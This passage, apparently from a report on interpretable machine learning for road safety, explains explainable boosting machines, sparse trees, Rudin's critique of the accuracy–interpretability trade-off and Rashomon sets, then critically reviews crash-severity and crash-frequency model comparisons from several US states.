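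The second stage looks for pairs of inputs that help explain the remaining error. In lecture slides on the method, Caruana (2020) describes freezing the curves, calculating the residuals and ranking all the pairs with an algorithm named FAST, which Lou and colleagues designed to need little computation. For each pair, FAST makes one cut on each input, dividing the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each. It tries every possible combination of positions for the two cuts and keeps the combination with the smallest squared error. The pairs that reduce the error most rank first, and the user decides how many to include.

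In the signal-plan example the curves are flat, so the average residual is +10 percentage points in two quadrants and −10 in the other two. FAST would rank this pair first, and adding it would bring the AUC back to 0.66. An analyst can draw each pair as a heatmap, a grid whose colours show how much each combination of values contributes. The model predicts by looking up one number for each curve and each heatmap and adding them.

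Lou and colleagues found that models without higher-order interactions were almost as accurate as the best unrestricted models on their datasets. They suggest this is because a model that allows every interaction has to estimate a complicated function from limited data, so its estimates vary a great deal from one sample to another. Leaving out higher-order interactions introduces some error but reduces this variation, and the reduction may outweigh the added error.

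The method still misses patterns that don't appear in any pair of hazards. Suppose there are three hazards, and the risk is 30% when exactly one or all three are present and 10% otherwise, with equal numbers of crashes in all eight combinations. For any two hazards, the average risk is then 20% in all four combinations, so a model with every curve and every pair has an AUC of 0.5. Such perfect cancellation is unlikely on real roads. If the risk is instead 45% when a road is fast, unlit and wet and 5% otherwise, roads that are fast and unlit have an average risk of 25%, and the pairs show much of the pattern.

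*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* notes that explainable boosting machines can include interactions of three or more inputs, but the software does not show them in its overall picture of the model. Adding these interactions makes the model more flexible but harder to interpret, which partly defeats the purpose of using the method.

Correlated inputs can also produce false pairs. If roads with more lanes carry more traffic, a real interaction between lanes and speed may appear in the ranking as one between traffic and speed. The predictions may be just as good, but an engineer reading the heatmap would draw the wrong conclusion about lanes. Lou and colleagues expect refitting the model after adding each pair to reduce this problem, though they relax that step for large datasets because it is slow. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*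 (Charran and Mahapatra, 2023) describes a related weakness, in which one input appears in most of the selected pairs.

### Optimal sparse trees and points scores

A small decision tree can represent interactions, because its second question can depend on the answer to the first. The weakness is in how older programs build trees. CART, a method from 1984, chooses the best first split, then the best split within each branch, and never changes an earlier split. Rudin warns that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate.

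CART fails on the signal-plan example. Splitting by plan gives two groups with a risk of 20% each, and so does splitting by hour. Neither split improves the predictions on its own, so CART, which evaluates only one split at a time, makes neither. A tree that makes both splits separates the 10% cells from the 30% cells perfectly.

Optimal methods judge the whole tree at once. They search for the model that minimises

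share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where size is, for example, the number of leaves, the end points of the tree. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

This objective would still fail here if it counted both kinds of error equally. No cell has a risk above 50%, so the optimal tree would be a single leaf that labels every crash as mild. If the analyst instead counts a missed severe crash as four false alarms, then flagging every crash, flagging none and making only one split all give a weighted error of 0.80 per crash. The tree with four leaves flags the two dangerous cells and has a weighted error of 0.55. This reduction of 0.25 exceeds the penalty of 0.03 for three extra leaves.

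Checking every possible tree would take far too long, so the software uses bounds. It skips all extensions of a partial tree if it can show that none will beat the best complete tree found so far. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT) as a search of this type. The tree it finds is provably optimal for yes/no inputs. A continuous input such as speed first has to be split into yes/no questions at chosen cut-offs, and the tree is optimal only for those cut-offs.

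Decision trees are poor at modeling gradual trends and many small effects that add up. If ten yes/no hazards each raise the odds by a different amount, a logistic regression needs ten weights and a constant, while a tree would need 1,024 leaves to give every combination its own risk.

A points score has the opposite strengths. Rudin's group developed RiskSLIM, which searches for whole-number weights between −10 and 10 and penalises each nonzero weight. Rudin reports that rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to give less accurate scores. But a points score is a sum, so it misses an interaction unless the analyst adds it as an input.

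### Where readability ends

| Model | Patterns it can represent | Patterns it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Straight lines, plus any curves and products the analyst adds | Whatever the analyst did not think of |
| Points score | A few effects that add up | Interactions, unless the analyst defines them as inputs |
| GAM | A curve or threshold for each input | All interactions |
| Explainable boosting machine | Curves and selected pairs | Interactions of three or more inputs that leave no trace in pairs |
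| Optimal sparse tree | Interactions among a few inputs | Gradual trends and many small effects |

Analysts can shrink most of the gaps in the last column by adding terms, but each addition makes the model harder to read. A GAM with 52 inputs has 52 curves, and adding 50 pairwise interactions brings the total to 102 plots. If lighting appears in six of those interactions, an engineer who wants to know the effect of a street light has to read one curve and six heatmaps, and the answer depends on six other features of the road.

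No source gives a number of terms at which a model stops being interpretable. Rudin's standard is that a model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. An explainable boosting machine with 100 terms does not meet it, though an analyst can still list the exact values of the largest contributions to any one prediction. Such a model is easier to inspect than a tree ensemble, but an engineer could not work through it by hand, as they can with the manual's formulas.

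### Rudin's argument that the trade-off is a myth

In 2018 Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. She applied this mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table with columns for age, speed and road width. She argues that complex methods often do no better than simple ones on such data once it has been carefully prepared.

She also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. When her team predicted failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. By reading the models, the team found errors in the records and false assumptions, and correcting these improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did.

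Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, had taken the opposite view in 2001, that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin replies that Breiman's simple models were linear models and CART trees, which she considers too simple. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, told Breiman at the time that his own readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin thinks such results are normal, though Breiman thought this one was an exception.

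Her defence therefore does not cover every readable model. It gives little support to logistic regression with only linear effects and no interaction terms, the model crash researchers often use to represent interpretable methods.

If a class of complex models includes every simple model, the best simple model cannot be more accurate than the best complex one across the whole population. The dispute is about how large the gap is, and whether an analyst with limited data can find the more accurate complex model.

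### Rashomon sets

Rudin's explanation for small gaps relies on the number of good models. Breiman had noticed that very different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into a definition. For a class of models F and a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

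R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ}

where L is the average loss on the training data and f̂ is the model with the lowest loss. If the best tree misclassifies 20% of crashes and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

The informal argument is that a large set of good models probably contains at least one that people can read. One of the 2019 paper's theorems shows what follows if it does. Suppose a simple class lies inside a complex one, and some simple model has a true loss within γ of the best complex model's. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

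training loss of the best simple model ≤ lowest true loss in the complex class + γ + b√(log(1/ε)/2n)

where n is the number of cases and b is the largest possible loss for one case. For 10,000 crashes, with b = 1 and ε = 0.01, the last term is 0.015. If γ is 0.01, the best simple model's training error is at most 2.5 percentage points above the lowest error that any complex model could achieve. But the theorem assumes that a good simple model exists, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can check this, because it depends on data that the analyst does not have.

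A further theorem estimates how likely the simple class is to contain a good model, by treating that class as a random sample of the complex class. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability, since the chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models.

However, readable models are not a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues accept. Additive models all lack interaction terms, so none can represent the pattern in the signal-plan example, and a million of them would be no better than one. The paper's more realistic theorem replaces random sampling with two conditions. The loss must be smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar losses, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. A large Rashomon set then contains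 many simple models. The second condition fails when the data contains a strong interaction and the simple class has no term for it.

Researchers have suggested comparing several different algorithms. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth looking for an interpretable model. This test works only if at least one of the algorithms leaves out interactions. On the signal-plan data, well-fitted boosted trees and neural networks would all reach an AUC of about 0.66, but their agreement would not show whether an additive model could match them. Comparing a GAM with an explainable boosting machine that includes pairwise interactions, and then with a tree ensemble, shows more directly how much accuracy the GAM loses by leaving interactions out.

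### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Two drivers in apparently identical crashes can have different injuries. Rudin calls such outcomes noisy, meaning that the inputs do not determine the result. Semenova, Chen and colleagues argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that noise leads to simple models in four steps.

1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. If a model misclassifies 10% of cases, the variance of its loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Flip 20% of the labels at random and the same model misclassifies 26%, with a variance of 0.19.
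2. Higher variance widens the likely gap between performance on the training data and on new data.
3. The analyst sees this gap when testing the model on held-back cases and chooses a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. The Rashomon ratio is larger in the simpler class, so good models make up a greater share of it and even simpler ones may be among them.

The fourth step is the least obvious. Its proof applies to decision trees and requires two assumptions. Every leaf of every good tree must classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and the data must include enough uninformative inputs that no good tree could rely on them alone. Calculations on 19 datasets showed the same trend for trees and linear models. According to the paper, its evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental, and it is unclear how to extend the classification results beyond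 simple counts of right and wrong answers.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) emphasises that the argument holds even if a complex process generated the data, because an analyst would still have to use a simpler class of models to avoid fitting the noise.

Noise does not remove interactions, so this theory may not apply to crash severity even though much depends on chance and police often misjudge injuries. In the signal-plan example, the outcome is very noisy, with risks of only 10% and 30%, yet the additive model still loses all predictive power. Rudin herself states that the simpler class of models must be able to represent functions from the complex class sufficiently well.

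The size of the dataset also matters. In the 2023 paper's formula for the gap between training and true performance, the main term is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. If nothing else changed, going from 5,000 crashes to 500,000 would make that term ten times smaller. Noise is therefore a strong reason to prefer a simple model when there are a few thousand records, but a much weaker one when there are half a million, as in Le's British crash data.

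### Models that are hard to find, and inputs without meaning

A good simple model may exist but be hard to find. Semenova, Rudin and Parr note that finding the best sparse tree, rule list or whole-number score can be NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In practice, the search is often faster than the worst case. The program that produced Rudin's three-rule model of re-arrest took less than a minute, and she wrote in 2025 that good sparse trees now take seconds or minutes to find, even for large datasets. But Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly optimise for sparsity take much longer to train than standard ones.

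The human effort needed to build an interpretable model may be a bigger drawback than any loss of accuracy. Somebody has to choose meaningful inputs, decide what interpretability requires and check the result. Rudin considers this worthwhile for high-stakes decisions because a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. She also accepts that many organisations have nobody trained to do this work, which is true of many road agencies.

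Images and raw signals are harder for simple models. A single frame from a high-definition traffic camera has about two million pixels, and no pixel has a fixed meaning, since the same one may show a lorry now and empty road a second later. A short formula using a few pixels would be useless, which is why Rudin says sparsity makes no sense there. Image labels are also less noisy in her sense, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair, so the argument from noise does not apply. She agrees that complex neural networks dominate vision and language.

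She proposes a network that compares parts of an image with typical parts from its training examples, such as the head of a particular species of bird, and adds up the similarities. She reports that these are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. They are interpretable only in a weaker sense, because a deep network still calculates the similarities. An agency could instead use a network to count vehicles and measure their speeds, then put those numbers into a readable crash model. The network would still be a black box, and the crash model could not use anything in the image beyond those numbers.

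### Is the trade-off real?

The philosophers Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, question whether accuracy and interpretability trade off at all, and know of no proof that they do. They contrast this with the conflict between certain statistical measures of fairness, which mathematicians have proved cannot all hold at once. A general proof is difficult because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition. In the signal-plan example, an additive model must lose accuracy, but a tree with four leaves is also readable and loses none.

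Grote and Buchholz call a trade-off genuine only if it is impossible to have both things fully and the choice is hard, with each option better in some respect. Some critics deny that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, either because "interpretability" is too vague or because experiments have found little practical benefit from readable models. Grote and Buchholz set both objections aside, assume that the trade-off exists in general, and look for situations in which one of the conditions fails.

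Rudin removes the first condition by finding a model that is both readable and accurate. Grote and Buchholz accept that this works for structured data with meaningful inputs, but point out that machine learning offers the largest benefits where the data lacks those qualities. The second condition fails when one aim clearly matters more. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can test its predictions in the laboratory, so for now accuracy matters more than understanding how it reached them.

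A road engineer choosing a shoulder width needs separate estimates of how each road feature affects crashes more than an accurate prediction of the total. A traffic operator who only needs to know when to lower a speed limit may reasonably put accuracy first, provided that somebody checks the model's warnings against later crashes.

Grote and Buchholz conclude that people can settle the choice in such settings without appealing to moral values, but this is less convincing when accuracy and transparency both matter. If a readable model misses ten more severe crashes a year than a black box but lets engineers catch errors in the data, better statistics can make the estimates of both effects more precise. The agency would still have to decide how many missed crashes to accept.

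## Comparisons of models on crash records

Road safety researchers often fit several types of model to the same crash records and report which one predicts best. The records are tables with meaningful columns, such as lighting and speed limit, and Rudin expects interpretable models to do well on this kind of data. Most of the studies nevertheless report that a black box predicted best. For injury severity, the most detailed comparison shows almost no gap in accuracy between good linear models and tree ensembles. The reported gaps are much larger for crash frequency, but those studies compared the black boxes with weak models or with models whose errors were never published.

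### Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists in Florida

In *Predicting Injury Severity in Vehicle-Non-Motorist Crashes*, Anowar ran twelve models on 12,563 Florida crashes, each involving one motor vehicle and one pedestrian or cyclist. Police reports supplied 52 inputs, including lighting, road type, both people's ages and any traffic violations. The injury was severe or fatal in 16.5% of crashes, moderate in 35.8%, and minor or absent in 47.7%. Anowar set aside 1,885 randomly chosen crashes, with the same mix of injuries, for the final test.

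| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.473 | 0.461 | 0.658 | 0.202 |
| Multinomial logit | 0.516 | 0.433 | 0.644 | 0.189 |
| Ordered probit | 0.504 | 0.408 | 0.627 | 0.193 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.516 | 0.476 | 0.657 | 0.192 |
| Random forest | 0.509 | 0.487 | 0.653 | 0.234 |
| XGBoost | 0.507 | 0.467 | 0.654 | 0.193 |
| LightGBM | 0.506 | 0.485 | 0.630 | 0.268 |
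| Gradient boosting | 0.528 | 0.447 | 0.659 | 0.187 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.489 | 0.436 | 0.614 | 0.208 |
| Small neural network | 0.455 | 0.431 | 0.593 | 0.328 |
| Deep neural network | 0.525 | 0.457 | 0.663 | 0.185 |
| Convolutional network | 0.497 | 0.285 | 0.616 | 0.197 |

The first four models use weighted sums of the inputs. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three injury classes, and the AUC is an average of three comparisons, each between one class and the other two.

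Which model is best depends on the measure. The deep network has the best AUC and Brier score, the random forest the best macro-F1, and gradient boosting the best accuracy. Logistic regression has a higher AUC than the forest, XGBoost or LightGBM, but a lower macro-F1 than any of them. Its accuracy is also below the 47.7% that labelling every crash minor would achieve, because Anowar gave the rarer classes extra weight in training. Anowar tuned the main models for macro-F1, so the forest might have had a higher AUC if it had been tuned for that instead.

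Some of these gaps could be due to chance. With 1,885 test crashes, a rough calculation gives each AUC a standard error, the typical error from sampling the test crashes, of about 0.01. All the models were tested on the same crashes, so part of that error cancels when two models are compared, and the standard error of a gap is probably nearer 0.007. The forest's AUC is only 0.005 lower than logistic regression's. Detecting a true gap of that size would take about 15,000 test crashes, more than Anowar had in total. LightGBM's AUC is 0.028 lower than logistic regression's, a gap of about four standard errors, which the choice of test crashes is unlikely to explain.

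The forest's lead over logistic regression in macro-F1, 0.026, is also probably too large to be due to chance. But it does not show that the forest found patterns that a weighted sum misses, because fitting the same weighted sum differently changed macro-F1 by about as much. The multinomial logit and the logistic regression use the same formula, yet their scores differ by 0.028. Anowar fitted the logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and apparently gave the rarer classes extra weight only in that version.

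The Brier scores also depend on how the models were fitted. The scores are so small that Anowar must have averaged them over the three classes. On that scale, predicting the overall class shares for every crash would score about 0.206. The forest and LightGBM do worse than this, and logistic regression does barely better. In a second experiment, Anowar trained four of the models on 8,794 crashes instead of the 10,678 used for the main results. The forest's Brier score improved from 0.234 to 0.194, which beats logistic regression, and its AUC rose from 0.653 to 0.662. LightGBM's Brier score improved from 0.268 to 0.200. Training on fewer crashes should not improve a model, so the gains must have come from different settings or chance. The logistic model's better calibration in the main results is therefore weak evidence that readable models are better calibrated in general.

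Anowar also asked three yes/no questions about the same crashes. The AUCs were:

| Question | Random forest | LightGBM | XGBoost | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or not | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.763 | 0.771 |
| Moderate or not | 0.567 | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.558 |
| Minor or not | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.624 | 0.640 |

On all three questions, the forest beats the linear model by 0.005 to 0.009, and the linear model equals or beats LightGBM and XGBoost. No model identifies moderate injuries much better than guessing would, and that category depends heavily on the police officer's judgement.

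For severe injuries, LightGBM has a macro-F1 of 0.687 and the linear model 0.638. Their AUCs are equal, so they rank crashes equally well, but they flag different numbers of crashes as severe. The linear model finds 65% of the severe crashes with a precision of 0.32, and LightGBM finds 45% with a precision of 0.49. An agency could adjust either model's threshold to bring its balance of recall and precision closer to the other's.

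Some of the printed figures for this question must be wrong. LightGBM and XGBoost were tested on the same crashes, but LightGBM's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 14% of those crashes were severe, and XGBoost's imply 19%. Anowar also compares the Brier scores with a "naive" score of 0.165, which is the score for predicting zero risk for every crash. Predicting the base rate would score 0.138, so the forest's 0.130 is only a slight improvement.

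All the linear models in this comparison are too long to fit on an index card. Most of the 52 inputs are categories, and the regression has a separate weight for each level of each category, so an engineer could look up any weight but could not keep the whole model in mind. The Florida results show that a model without interactions can rank injuries about as well as a tree ensemble, but not how much accuracy an agency would lose by cutting the formula to ten terms.

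### A larger gap in New York City

Tree ensembles have a clearer lead in *RaX-Crash*, which also has a more realistic test. It trains models on 20,000 New York City crashes and tests how well they predict whether each of the next 5,000 resulted in no injury, injury or death. XGBoost was right in 78.3% of cases, the random forest in 77.9% and logistic regression in 73.4%. XGBoost labelled 243 more crashes correctly than logistic regression, a gap several times larger than sampling error could explain. The macro-F1 scores were 0.566 for XGBoost and 0.413 for logistic regression.

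The regression used a straight line for every numeric input, including the hour of the crash, latitude, longitude and the average age of the people involved. According to SHAP, those four were among the seven inputs with the most influence on XGBoost. A straight line through the hours of the day puts midnight and 11 p.m. at opposite ends of the scale, although they are an hour apart. A straight line in longitude can only make risk rise or fall steadily from west to east, so it cannot pick out a dangerous neighbourhood. A GAM could fit curves to hour and age, and an explainable boosting machine could also model latitude and longitude together, producing a map of risk. The study tested neither, so the gap of five percentage points is the accuracy lost by using straight lines, not by using a readable model. The study's list of inputs also includes the "distribution of injury outcomes", which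 would reveal part of what the models were meant to predict if they used it.

XGBoost had low recall for fatal crashes, probably finding two of the 26 in the test period. The forest found one and logistic regression found none. A difference of two crashes is too small to justify choosing one model over another.

At least one study has tested explainable boosting machines on crash records. *Explainable Boosting Machine: A Contemporary Glass-Box Model* (2023) used two years of crashes in New Jersey work zones and found that the interpretable model did better than LightGBM, XGBoost and KTBoost, another boosted ensemble. The interpretable model had a precision of 81.4% and a recall of 82.5%. Its Matthews correlation, which measures the agreement between predicted and actual classes (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was a more modest 0.43.

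A restricted model could plausibly outperform the three ensembles. Lou and colleagues' explanation, that leaving out higher-order interactions makes estimates steadier, applies well to a small set of work-zone crashes. But the researchers also tuned the explainable boosting machine with an automated search and trained it on data that included artificial examples of the rarer outcome. Its lead is evidence about the type of model only if the ensembles were tuned and trained with equal care. Artificial examples also do not always help. In Florida, they lowered the forest's macro-F1 from 0.481 to 0.452.

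### A reported win for deep learning

Koohfar and Kumar (2025), in *Crash Severity Prediction Using Deep Learning Approaches*, report a much larger gap. They trained seven models on three quarters of a set of 15,840 crashes on Interstate 64 in Virginia from 2015 to 2021, and tested them on the rest. A hybrid of two kinds of neural network reached an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.42 for logistic regression and 0.32 for a decision tree. They conclude that deep learning performs better because it can represent complex, nonlinear patterns.

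Koohfar and Kumar's hybrid model was right 72% of the time, but a model that always predicted "no injury" would be right 74% of the time on their data, because no one was hurt in 11,697 of the crashes. However, they used artificial crashes to balance the classes. If the test data contained equal numbers of each of the four severity levels, always predicting "no injury" would be right only 25% of the time, and 72% would be a good result.

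It is unclear from the results whether the models were tested on balanced or unbalanced data. When all classes are the same size, accuracy equals the average recall over the classes. The two figures match for logistic regression (0.42 and 0.42) and nearly match for the hybrid (0.72 and 0.729). But the nearest-neighbour model has an accuracy of 0.71 and a recall of 0.25, a pattern that occurs when a model gives nearly every crash the same label on unbalanced data. Either the models were tested on different data or Koohfar and Kumar averaged recall differently for different models, and in both cases the figures are not comparable. Koohfar and Kumar also left tree ensembles out of the comparison, although they used one to select the inputs.

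Ogungbire, Kalambay and colleagues (2023) compared ordered logit and probit models, two tree ensembles and two neural networks in *Deep Learning, Machine Learning, or Statistical Models for Weather-related Crash Severity Prediction*. The best model changed with the severity level. TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data, was best for severe injuries and for crashes with only property damage, while the random forest was best for moderate injuries, with an F1 of 57%.

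TabNet's reported precision of 8.45% and F1 of 28.78% for severe injuries cannot both be correct. At that precision, even a model that found every severe crash would have an F1 of only 15.6%. The figures for property damage, a precision of 79.62% and an F1 of 92.1%, are also incompatible, because the highest possible F1 at that precision is 88.7%. If the precision for severe injuries is correct, the results are still a practical warning, because about eleven of every twelve crashes that the best model flagged as severe were not.

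### Errors in the injury records

Errors in the records may partly explain why such different models perform alike in Florida. FHWA's *The Development of Crash Modification Factors* (2020) linked police reports in Utah to hospital records and found that one in five people the police had recorded as severely injured received no hospital treatment, while more than 3,000 people a year recorded as uninjured did. Some internal injuries show up only on a hospital scan, and some wounds look worse at the roadside than they are.

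Random errors in how officers record injuries limit every model's accuracy, but a model can learn errors that follow a pattern. If officers overrate injuries more often at night, for instance, a tree ensemble could learn this pattern and predict the recorded severity better without predicting the actual severity better.

Recording practices also change over time. After Utah redesigned its crash form, the share of people recorded as severely injured in police reports fell by almost half, while the share based on hospital diagnoses stayed about the same. Any model trained on the old forms would have predicted far too many severe injuries on the new ones. An analyst could correct most of this error in a logistic regression by changing its constant. A tree ensemble would need a separate recalibration step, which is not difficult, but the analyst has to know it is needed.

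### Crash frequency at Texas junctions

Studies of crash frequency report much larger gains from black-box models. In *Predicting Crash Occurrence at Intersections in Texas*, Charm, Wang and colleagues modelled ten years of crashes at 707,161 junctions using 42 inputs. The average junction had 3.18 crashes, but 74% had none and one had 996. The researchers trained each model on a random 70% of the junctions and tested it on the rest.

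The random forest had an R-squared of 0.534, LightGBM 0.531 and XGBoost 0.527. The regression was a zero-inflated negative binomial model, which adds to the usual formula a separate probability that a site has no crashes. Its R-squared was −1.44, which means that its predictions were less accurate than predicting the average for every junction.

The gap of nearly two points of R-squared is weak evidence about readable models, because this regression was broken. Its root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, was 59 crashes. Predicting the average count everywhere would give an error of about 15.6, the standard deviation of the counts. An error of 59 would imply an R-squared of about −13, so the two printed figures for the regression are inconsistent.

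A likely cause of the regression's error is the way traffic entered the formula. The Highway Safety Manual uses the logarithm of traffic, but Charm and colleagues used traffic itself, rescaled so that one unit was a standard deviation, or 3,208 vehicles a day on the major road. Their regression predicts 144% more crashes for each extra unit. If that effect held at every level of traffic, a junction with 33,000 vehicles a day would have about 7,500 times as many crashes as one with average traffic. The exponent of 0.79 in the manual's formula for rural junctions implies about 14 times as many. Using the logarithm would have kept the formula just as readable and would probably have removed most of the error. A forest does not need this correction, which saves the analyst time.

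The published version (Charm, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added a negative binomial-Lindley regression, the type that Das and colleagues used for city roads in Texas. The forest was still the most accurate model. This result supports the forest more strongly than the comparison with the first regression did, although a different distribution does not by itself correct how traffic enters the formula.

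Most Texas junctions are quiet and have no traffic lights, and a model can get a good R-squared by separating them from the busy ones. When Charm and colleagues looked only at junctions with lights and more than 500 vehicles a day, the forest's R-squared fell to 0.245. LightGBM did best, at 0.261, so even the best black box accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between the junctions where most agencies would spend their money. The study has no regression result for this group, so the accuracy gap between regression and the black-box models there is unknown.

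Charm and colleagues prefer a higher figure for the forest, an R-squared of 0.832. It comes from data in which they had duplicated junctions with crashes and removed some without. Duplicates can inflate a score if copies of the same junction are in both the training and test data. Even if none are, junctions with crashes make up a far larger share of the resampled data than of junctions in Texas.

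The researchers trusted the forest less, despite its accuracy, when they wanted to know what causes crashes. A rural location raised the predicted number of crashes at a junction in the forest but lowered it in XGBoost. The effects of speed limits and the number of lanes on the minor road also differed in direction between the models. For questions about causes, the researchers therefore relied more on the regression, which at least came with significance tests. That choice is hard to defend, because a regression that predicts so badly is not a sound basis for judging individual effects.

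### Road segments in Virginia

*Investigating the Applicability of Machine Learning to the Development of Safety Performance Functions* (2026), a Virginia Tech report, describes the largest improvement over a regression that had any predictive power. The best model was ExtraTrees, a tree ensemble with partly random cut-off points. Compared with a zero-inflated negative binomial model, machine learning halved the mean absolute error and raised R-squared from 0.22 to 0.90. If those figures held on new roads, they would be a strong argument for replacing the formulas in the Highway Safety Manual.

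Whether the regression is less accurate because it is readable depends first on the inputs. The report uses traffic, segment length, speed limits, curvature and whether a segment is, for example, a bridge or a merging lane. One of its main findings is that traffic and length alone are not enough. If the regression had only those two inputs, much of the gain came from the additional inputs, which a regression could also use.

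The meaning of the jump to 0.90 also depends on how the researchers divided the data. Suppose a segment had four crashes one year, five the next and six the year after. If a random split puts two of those years in the training data, a tree ensemble can identify the segment by its exact length and curvature and predict something close to its past average, which a regression with a dozen coefficients cannot do. The ensemble would then be using the site's crash history, so it should be compared with the empirical Bayes estimate, which also uses that history. The report's abstract and key findings leave both questions open, so the jump cannot yet be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model.

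Such a high score is possible even with random variation in crash counts. If counts vary around each site's true average as a Poisson model assumes, the highest possible R-squared is 1 − mean/variance, which is 0.987 for the ten-year counts at Texas junctions. Averaging crashes over several years reduces the role of chance, and the Virginia researchers found that models built on such averages were better than models built on single years. But a count regression is designed for whole numbers, which averages often are not, so a fair comparison would also have to ensure that both models predicted the same quantity.

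The ensemble's errors grew with the number of crashes on a segment. For network screening, errors on high-crash segments matter more than the average error. The researchers suggest building separate models for the few roads with many crashes.

### Rail crossings in Tennessee

*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning and Statistical Models for Railroad–Highway Grade Crossing Safety* (2025) concludes that machine learning predicts crashes significantly better than negative binomial regression. It covers 807 crossings in Tennessee from 2010 to 2023, with about 161 of them kept for testing.

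| Model | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with convolutional network | 21.4 | 3.2 |
| Elastic net | 27.0 | 3.7 |
| Autoencoder with neural network | 35.2 | 4.4 |
| Random forest | 41.8 | 3.5 |
| XGBoost | 57.2 | 3.5 |

The regression is missing from these results because the study reports how well the regression fits the data but not its prediction error, so it cannot be compared with the best network's error of 3.2. The study also includes no significance tests between models, so its results do not support the claim of a significant improvement.

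All five models have large errors. The average crossing had 1.84 crashes. Predicting zero crashes at every crossing would give a mean absolute error equal to that average, so its error would be lower than that of all five models unless the test crossings had many more crashes than the rest. A model with nearly twice the error of predicting zero needs other evidence that it is useful, such as a good ranking of the crossings.

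The second-best model by squared error was an elastic net, an interpretable linear regression that shrinks its weights and can drop weak inputs. A separate search procedure chose only how much to shrink the weights. The elastic net's error was well below that of the forest or XGBoost. This does not prove that linear models suit rail crossings, because one crossing in the data had 64 crashes. With 161 test crossings, an error of 60 at a single crossing adds 22 to the mean squared error, which is more than the gap between the transformer and the forest.

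The study criticizes the regression because only three inputs were statistically significant, while SHAP ranked others, such as the share of trucks, as important in the machine-learning models. But SHAP measures how much a model uses an input, and a model can rely heavily on an input whose effect is uncertain. One of the three significant results also looks like a mistake. The coefficient for crossings without an asphalt surface is −1.05 with a standard error of 1.00, which gives a z-value of −1.05, but the study reports −3.66. As with the two constants in the Highway Safety Manual's draft, readers can find this discrepancy because the study prints the whole regression.

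### How the field compares models

Such weaknesses are common in the field. In their review of machine learning for crash prediction, Ali and colleagues criticise severity studies for using inconsistent injury classes, and criticise frequency models for being unable to forecast future crashes. Drawing on this and other reviews, Anowar adds that more than 70% of published studies do not explicitly deal with the rarity of severe crashes. Anowar also reports that researchers have used at least 23 ways of splitting data into training and test sets and almost never check calibration.

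The choice of injury classes can affect AUC more than the choice of model. In Florida, the same type of forest had an AUC of 0.653 when it separated three levels of injury and 0.777 when it separated severe injuries from the rest. That difference is more than ten times the forest's lead over the linear model. Anowar lists earlier studies whose best models had AUCs from 0.70 in Queensland to 0.86 in the Pakistani city of Rawalpindi, but these studies used different injury classes as well as different roads. Comparing a logistic regression from one paper with a tree ensemble from another therefore doesn't show which type of model is more accurate, even when both papers report the same measure.

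The lack of forecasts matters most for crash frequency. An agency that ranks junctions for rebuilding needs to know where crashes will happen over the next few years, after traffic and vehicles have changed. The Texas and Tennessee studies divided their sites at random and tested the models on other sites over the same years, so they do not show whether a tree ensemble would keep its lead in later years. Among the studies with usable figures for both readable models and tree ensembles, only *RaX-Crash* tested its models on later crashes, and its test period covered just 5,000 crashes.

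### The remaining gap, and deep networks

For crash severity, the Florida results are the best available estimate of the accuracy gap when all models have the same inputs, the same test crashes and reasonable tuning. The random forest's AUC is at most 0.009 higher than the linear support vector machine's. For severe injuries it is 0.006 higher, which means the forest ranks six more pairs of crashes correctly in every 1,000. A gap that small would rarely change an agency's decision, and errors in police records could easily have a larger effect. The gap can be larger when the regression has to treat the effects of time and place as straight lines, as in New York, where it was five percentage points.

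No comparable estimate exists for crash frequency. To get one, researchers would have to fit a negative binomial model with the logarithm of traffic and the same inputs as the ensemble, then test it on later years. The forest was more accurate than the second Texas regression, which suggests that some gap would remain, since junctions differ in ways that a simple formula could easily miss. An explainable boosting machine would be a useful third model in that test.

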